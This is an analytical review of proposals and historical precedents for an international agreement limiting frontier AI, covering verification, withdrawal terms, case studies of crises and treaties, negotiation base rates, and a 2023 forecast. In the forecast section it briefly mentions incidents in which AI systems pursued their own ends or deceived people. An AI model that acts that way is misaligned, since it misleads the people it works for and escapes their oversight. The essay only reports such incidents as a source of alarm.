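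Companies already log their experiments, and often their employees' screens and keystrokes, so most of the records auditors would need exist. Auditors could use AI agents to search them. With this access, they could enforce much finer rules than a limit on computing operations, such as a ban on letting AI run its own research or a limit on how much a model may improve after its initial training. To look for hidden projects, they would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips companies declare, then check satellite pictures and electricity use.

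One objection is that neither government would let its main rival read its leading companies' files. Choussat and Khoja reply that the companies' secrets are leaking anyway. Employees change jobs, spies can bribe or threaten them, and no company can reliably keep out a determined state. They add that if one country refused access, the other could still slow it down with export controls or sabotage.

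Their reply is only partly convincing. Spies get some of a company's secrets, late and with some risk of being caught, whereas these auditors would get nearly all of them at once. The files may also describe work for the armed forces, or flaws in other people's software. Washington seems very unlikely to let Chinese auditors read Anthropic's and OpenAI's notes on the weaknesses they found in encryption. Beijing might refuse for the same reason Khrushchev did, if inspections would show how few advanced chips its companies have. The fallback, sabotage, is worse because it could easily start the kind of conflict an agreement should prevent.

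Choussat and Khoja compare their auditors to the Soviet and American inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. But under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Privacy-preserving technology would be the equivalent of those covers for an AI company, but the proposal does not rely on it.

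Two determined governments could start before the verification hardware is ready. Outside evaluators already have employee-like access at Anthropic, so the practical methods are being worked out domestically. Both governments could vet inspectors from third countries, and would find them easier to accept than a rival's officials. The inspectors would need to see much less if the agreement limited only the largest training runs.

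### Fixed terms and ways out

A government that fears being trapped in a bad agreement may sign if it can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier treaties handled this in eight cases, counting the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol as one.

| Treaty | Fixed term | Notice needed to leave | Members that gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years | 2 years | Japan |
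| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | None | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | 3 months | None |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol | None; no exit for 4 years | 1 year | None |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | None; no exit for 3 years | 1 year | United States, twice |
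| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | None | 1 year | None |

Finke gives the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets it at three. None of the eight treaties includes a condition for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. An AI agreement probably needs one, since most people who want a limit want it only until the technology is safe.

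Finke grades several possible conditions for ending the limits, and none does well on every criterion. A fixed date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race again. A period without AI incidents is also fairly easy to check, but it would be weak evidence about more powerful models, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety research is the most relevant condition but the hardest to define.

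He therefore recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond in time if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

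A right to leave can make a government willing to join an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a government thinks it has a 70% chance of gaining 10 units a year from an agreement and a 30% chance of losing 30 units a year. If it must stay for ten years, its expected gain is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so it refuses. If it can leave after one bad year, its expected gain is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 30 = 61, so it joins.

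Four months' notice lets a member react quickly to an outsider, but it also gives that member only four months to react if its main rival in the agreement withdraws. A government that expects this has a reason to keep chips and researchers ready, and its rival may read those preparations as a plan to leave. A longer notice period, like the two years in the Washington Naval Treaty, would make the partnership steadier but appeal less to a government worried about outsiders.

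Finke argues that exit rights make states more willing to join, but his survey doesn't measure this effect. All eight treaties had members and some way out, so they can't show which states would have refused to join without one. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement could build frontier AI, partly because the naval treaty was fairly successful. But that treaty also had an exit, which Japan used as soon as the term allowed.

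The last column of the table is also a poor guide to how well these treaties held. Russia suspended its participation in START's successor in 2023 without formally withdrawing. The Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention with three months' notice, but it chose to stay in and cheat. Terms that let members break an AI agreement undetected are therefore a greater threat to it than a clause that lets them withdraw.

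## How far the case studies can be trusted

Most explanations of why some agreements came quickly rest on comparisons of a few past cases. Researchers choose the cases, decide what counts as success, and know how each one ended before they look for causes. Their conclusions may still be right, but different choices would often have changed them.

### Studies of crises

The newsletter that misdated the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also contains one of the most direct studies of "warning shots". It examines whether governments reached an international agreement in response to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. These cases are well documented, come up often in discussions of AI, and differ in how much cooperation followed. The newsletter finds agreement more likely under five conditions: an established body with the right expertise, a clear cause, harm across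 borders, governments with compatible interests, and a solution ready to use.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five causes, and the newsletter presents its list as a rough guide, not a predictive model. It also defines a warning shot broadly enough to include the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made AI's abilities obvious to governments. By that definition, the first AI warning shot has already happened, and it led to summits and safety institutes but no binding agreement on frontier AI.

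In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) studied three crises for Chatham House, a British foreign policy think tank: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry computer attack, and COVID-19. They chose crises that differed in scale and in the kind of response, and drew on documents and expert interviews. The outcome they examined was any lasting improvement in how governments manage a risk, including changes within one country. They credit such improvements to four factors: how leaders describe the problem, whether somebody has recognised authority to act, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main players' incentives align.

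#### WannaCry

WannaCry is the closest of the three to an AI incident. In May 2017 it spread between computers by itself, encrypted their files and demanded payment in bitcoin. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It hit over a third of the trusts that run Britain's public hospitals, which cancelled appointments and procedures. The attack cost the health service £92 million and the world about $8 billion. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw WannaCry used two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent security researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying an internet address.

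Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies after the attack. Wilkinson and colleagues found very little change internationally, which they blame on the lack of any institution with jurisdiction. They do think the attack helped states agree that hospitals are off limits, but UN experts had been writing rules of that kind since 2015, so the effect is hard to see.

The missing institution is also only one possible explanation for the lack of an agreement after WannaCry. Investigators traced the attack to a group linked to North Korea, which was unlikely to sign anything. The attackers had used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and governments that own such tools have reasons to avoid strict rules about them. An institution and a common interest among rivals were both missing, so this case cannot establish which absence mattered.

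#### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies cover COVID-19 but disagree about what was missing. The newsletter treats the World Health Organization as an existing institution that could not overcome the politics. Wilkinson and colleagues say there were "no institutional foundations to empower", because the organisation was already weak and could not enforce anything. If researchers call an institution weak because it failed, the claim that strong institutions succeed becomes true by definition.

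The Chatham House list also changes within the paper. The paper's summary attributes the success after 2008 to existing institutions, a clear understanding of the cause, concentrated authority, and harm that fell equally on all major powers. Equal harm was not on the earlier list, and Chernobyl counts against it. American and Chinese experts helped write the conventions even though the fallout landed mostly on the Soviet Union and Europe.

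### Studies of existing agreements

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) starts from agreements instead of crises. Its five cases all deal with technologies that have both peaceful and military uses: the IAEA, the START treaties on nuclear arms, the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectorate, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls. For each case, the paper examines its purpose, its powers, how members made decisions, and what happened when a member broke the rules.

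The study's main conclusion is that an agreement needs strong means of verification. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme supports this, but the other cases support it less clearly. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA's inspectors, exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russia protected it in the Security Council. Each case study included a search for violations, so it is unsurprising that they turned up both with and without inspectors. The five cases are fairly good evidence that inspections help establish the facts after a violation. They don't show how much inspections deter cheating, and the study was not designed to measure how long any agreement took to reach.

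Studying a complete set of treaties avoids the problem of hand-picked cases. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight, not even a procedure for raising complaints. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026 without a successor.

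That pattern is a reason for caution about most of the famous fast cases, which date from 1963 to 1997. Wan and colleagues think verified agreements need mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable, and that such a time has passed. Even with the same staff, the IAEA might well find it harder today to repeat its 1986 performance.

### The cases and the seven conditions

The table shows whether each condition was present when talks began, or when governments decided against an agreement. A question mark means the point is disputed or the record supports either answer, and a dash means no private industry was much involved. Times are measured from the start of talks until the treaty entered into force or, if there was no treaty, until working rules were in place.

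| Case | Visible failure | Rivals' common interest | Ready institution | Industry support | Shared standard | Chokepoint | Checkable terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922 | No | Yes | No | ? | No | No | Yes | Treaty, 21 months |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | No | ? | – | No | ? | ? | No agreement |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | No | – | ? | No | Yes | Treaty, almost 5 years (3 months from final round) |
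| Biological weapons, 1972 | No | ? | Yes | – | No | No | No | Treaty, over 5 years; secretly broken |
| Law of the Sea, 1982 | No | ? | Yes | No | No | No | ? | Treaty, 21 years |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1976 | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Guidelines, 9 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No | Yes | ? | No | No | Yes | Voluntary guidelines only |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Two treaties, 3 and 7 months |
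| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Treaty, 25 months |
| Financial Action Task Force, 1990 | No | No | No | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recommendations, 9 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | No | No | No | ? | No | No | ? | Treaty, 18 months |
| Basel III, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Standard, 25 months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | No | ? | Non-binding plan only |
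| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | No | No | ? | ? | No | No | No new agreement |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Yes | ? | ? | ? | No | ? | ? | Not in force after 5 years |

If one fast agreement lacked a condition, that condition is not necessary. The naval treaty and the Financial Action Task Force both came about quickly without a visible failure to prompt them, so governments don't have to wait for a disaster. The Mine Ban Treaty had no ready institution, shared standard or chokepoint, yet it took 18 months.

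A condition present in a slow or failed case cannot be sufficient for a fast agreement. Three Mile Island combined a visible failure, a ready institution and terms that governments could have checked, but led only to guidelines.

The Mine Ban Treaty and the task force lacked a common interest among rivals, but they could work without the rivals' participation. An agreement on frontier AI would need rival powers to take part, so the cases that also needed them are a better guide. Of these, the naval treaty, the test ban, the suppliers' guidelines and the Chernobyl conventions all had a common interest among rivals, and the Baruch Plan did not.

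Checkable terms appear to have the best record. Four of the five cases that took under two years had them. The fifth, the Mine Ban Treaty, is marked with a question mark because it makes members report on their stockpiles but has no inspectors. If that mark were changed to a "No", checkable terms would no longer look necessary either.

The column on industry has hardly any clear answers, because companies in the same industry often disagreed, as they do over AI, and because historians have paid little attention to the companies in several cases. The belief that industry support speeds up an agreement rests largely on the Montreal Protocol, which DuPont only partly supported. Banks lobbied against higher capital requirements in 2010, but negotiators still agreed on them in about the time the Montreal Protocol took.

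### What can go wrong in a comparison like this

#### Famous successes

People study agreements that exist. Suppose that 100 accidents happen, 60 of them in fields with an international body, and that one accident in ten leads to a treaty whether or not the field has a body. That produces ten treaties, six of them in fields with a body. Someone who studies only those ten will find a body behind most of them and may conclude that it helped bring them about, though in this example it made no difference.

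Adding failed proposals to the case studies helps, but historians write about dramatic failures like the Baruch Plan. A proposal that a committee quietly dropped leaves little to study.

Speed also makes a case famous, whether or not it resembles AI. Finke considers the 1991 START treaty perhaps the closest precedent for limiting frontier AI, because it had detailed technical limits and elaborate checks. It seldom appears among examples of quick diplomacy because the talks began in 1982 and the treaty entered into force in 1994.

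#### Few cases and conditions that come together

Seven conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 2⁷, or 128, ways, and fifteen cases can cover at most 15 of them. The effect of a chokepoint would be clearest from two cases that were alike in everything else, but no such pair exists. All three clear chokepoint cases in the table also had checkable terms, so we can't tell from the table which of the two was responsible for the outcome.

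The seven conditions may also be the wrong ones. Paul Scharre, in a passage reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, stresses the number of countries a weapons ban needs and the simplicity of the rule, and the table has no column for either. European armies kept to the rule "no gas" in the Second World War but failed to spare civilians from bombing, which had no equally clear rule.

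#### Hindsight

When we know how a negotiation ended, it is easy to credit its success to conditions that did not exist yet. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, substitutes were not ready, the best evidence about chlorine was only just arriving, and there was no fund for poorer countries. Yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, known alternatives and financial help for poorer countries. The newsletter similarly says that DuPont already had profitable substitutes and that the proposed treaty included a fund. These explanations fit the stronger agreement of 1990 better.

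It is even easier to infer a common interest in hindsight. The table lists "Yes" for the test ban because Moscow and Washington signed it, but an observer early in 1963, who had seen Moscow refuse much the same offer three times, could reasonably have written "No". Someone assessing the United States and China today also has to judge without knowing the outcome.

#### Different clocks

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites the Montreal Protocol as proof that swift action is sometimes possible, but the newsletter counts about 14 years from the first warnings to the agreement. Comparing the protocol's nine months of talks with the Law of the Sea Convention's 21 years exaggerates the gap, because the first figure covers only negotiation and the second runs until the convention entered into force.

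### How long agreements usually take

A base rate, the typical figure for a whole class of events, is a check on memorable examples. Political scientists have compiled several for negotiations. Gilligan and Simonelli's *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* records how long 170 negotiations lasted, who made the first proposal, and how many states took part. Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* examines the length of negotiations for 88 regional trade agreements. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* covers the time between signature and entry into force for 50 treaties, more than half of them on intellectual property.

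The middle rows of the table below come from a 2023 estimate of how long the United States and China would need to negotiate limits on AI training.

| Agreements | Period measured | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Regional trade agreements | Announced start of talks to deal | 2.3 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 years |
| Security agreements among these that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 years |
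| American agreements with Moscow on strategic nuclear arms | Start of talks to signature | 3.4 years |
| IAEA inspection agreements with richer countries | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force | 9.4 years |
| KEI's treaties outside intellectual property | Signature to entry into force | 3.4 years (median 1.9) |

A multilateral agreement that took the average 2.9 years to sign and then the median 1.9 years to enter into force would need almost five years in all. The sum is rough, because it combines two different samples and counts from the first proposal, but it suggests that an agreement completed within two years is unusual. The 2023 estimate for the AI agreement, which already allowed for frightened governments working faster than usual, was about four years, with a 90% range of two to eight. If the remaining 10% is split evenly between the two ends, the chance of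 signing within two years is about one in 20.

Even these averages make diplomacy look better than it is, because they include only negotiations that ended in an agreement. Konken and Lee (2020) studied failed negotiations in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic...*. About a third of American and Canadian attempts at investment treaties failed. For trade agreements between 1980 and 2020, the failure rate was 42% for the United States and 50% for Canada. Where talks failed, the United States often signed a declaration of three to five pages instead. A general statement at the end of an AI summit may likewise be a substitute for an agreement that failed.

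Larger samples can also test single conditions. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) found in 168 negotiations that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks tended to be shorter on most subjects but longer on security. This weakens the case that having an institution ready will speed up an AI agreement, since the United States and China both treat frontier AI partly as a security matter. Perhaps great powers themselves handle the security questions they care most about and leave the rest to organisations.

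*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample of agreements, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as temporary ones. This supports Finke's proposal for a five-year term. But governments may choose end dates for agreements that were already easier to negotiate, so adding an end date to a hard agreement might not halve the negotiating time.

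### Whether AI is like the earlier cases

Even a perfect study of past agreements would help only if AI resembles what those agreements covered. Nuclear weapons are the most popular comparison, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works, and excluded any that made no recommendations or didn't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Her sample therefore probably leans towards people who find the comparison useful.

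Hatz looked at how the authors use nuclear history, not at whether their advice works. She concludes that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ. It supplies a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, provides examples of failed plans to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. These conclusions are reasonable, but they don't show how quickly governments will agree.

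Critics of the comparison usually list the ways in which AI is different. The differences matter for some lessons and not for others.

**Private developers.** Companies build frontier AI, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs. Private ownership changes what an agreement has to contain but doesn't seem to prevent a quick one. Private companies also made CFCs and ran the banks, and both industries got international rules in a little over two years.

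Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one purpose, AI has thousands of uses, so a broad ban would sacrifice many benefits, as a ban on lending would. Banking regulators avoided this by regulating one measurable quantity, capital, and leaving banks to do most of what they did before. AI has no measure of risk that good, so its many uses are a serious obstacle to a quick agreement on limits, but a much smaller obstacle to one on warnings.

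**Rapid change.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that AI moves faster than the problems climate diplomacy deals with, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition. Older agreements struggled with much slower change. Wasil and colleagues report that new missile types complicated the last US–Russian nuclear treaty, and that Russia blocked updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists by using the Arrangement's consensus rule. No case in the table concerned a technology that could change this much during the talks, so the cases can't reliably show what happens when one does.

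Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviewed, found that even the secrecy at Los Alamos did not keep the bomb's design from Soviet spies. But a country with the design still had to produce the plutonium, whereas a stolen or published AI model is the finished product. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, concede that a leaked model has no direct nuclear parallel and that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation to detect. The lessons from nuclear export controls therefore apply to training a model, but hardly at all to recovering one that has been stolen or published.

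Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in how much a country gains by building more, a difference that gets less attention and may matter more for rivals. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in work excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, point out that extra warheads add little once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, and they see no such plateau for AI. A superpower with enough warheads could accept a limit without losing much, but a government that expects every improvement in AI to be useful has no natural point at which to stop.

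The lesson also depends on which point in the nuclear era is compared with today. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If Washington and Beijing have reached that point, the late 1960s are the right comparison and a deal is likely. Trump's talk of a lead of a year or more sounds closer to 1946. Hatz suggests that AI may be developing so fast that the best comparison goes out of date before researchers finish studying it.

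Pessimists usually compare AI to climate change, which Wilkinson and colleagues use as a warning that a crisis can drag on without an adequate response. In both cases, the profits come now and much of the harm may come later. But almost every country emits greenhouse gases, while only a few train frontier models. The number of governments that have to agree on AI is therefore much closer to the number in arms control between two superpowers, which Scharre considers the easier kind of arms control.

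### A forecast from 2023

The case studies don't show whether governments would have time to put an AI safety agreement into effect before it stopped being useful. In 2023 a forecaster put the chance that they would at 40% or more. The forecast was for an agreement that would ban training runs likely to produce powerful but misaligned systems, verify the ban through inspections and records from the chips, and keep advanced chips from countries outside the agreement.

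The forecast started with a "risk awareness moment", when officials become worried enough about extreme risks that drastic measures become possible. It gave a 44% chance that American officials were already having one in 2023, and a little over half for Chinese officials. If no such moment was under way, it gave a 60% chance of one by 2026. It then reused the estimate of four years for negotiations and allowed six to twelve months for inspections to begin.

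The deadline depended on when transformative AI would arrive, which the forecast defined as AI able to raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to over 20%. According to the forecast, about two years before then, economies would probably already depend too heavily on AI to regulate it. The forecast based the arrival date on a review of other forecasts, whose median was 2045 and whose early end was 2025.

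The forecast does not show how these pieces combine into 40%, but the arrival date of transformative AI matters most because it is far more uncertain than the diplomacy. An awareness moment in 2026, four years of talks and a year of preparation lead to 2031, which leaves enough time if transformative AI comes after 2033. Negotiators would have more than a decade to spare if it comes in 2045, but if it comes in 2030, even the fastest treaty in the table might not leave much time to act.

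The forecast listed events likely to cause alarm: incidents in which AI systems pursued their own ends or deceived people, big jumps in ability such as a GPT-5 or GPT-6, and more prominent people calling for urgent measures. Most of these have now happened, and the American and Chinese governments have begun to talk. But drastic measures look out of reach while the American president refuses to slow down. *Architecture Without an Architect?* describes movement in the other direction between 2023 and 2025, when Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes and the 2025 summit dropped "safety" from its title, becoming what many attendees called a trade show.

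Governments might also have enough time but not use it. The researcher who supplied the four-year estimate put the chance of serious talks at only about 40%, even after an awareness moment in both countries and a strong push from campaigners. He based this on a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted, and then a 70% chance that they would start serious talks with China. Multiplying his 40% by the 40% chance of adequate time gives a 16% chance of both. This treats the two as independent, which they probably are not, since frightened governments would be more likely to start talks and to hurry them.

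The assumption about economic dependence now looks too optimistic, because so much of the American stock market already depends on AI. No government has opened negotiations on limits, so the time allowed for talks has not started. If the United States and China started in January 2027 and took the estimated four years, inspectors would begin work in the second half of 2031. By then, efficiency gains could have made any compute threshold chosen at the start of the talks obsolete.
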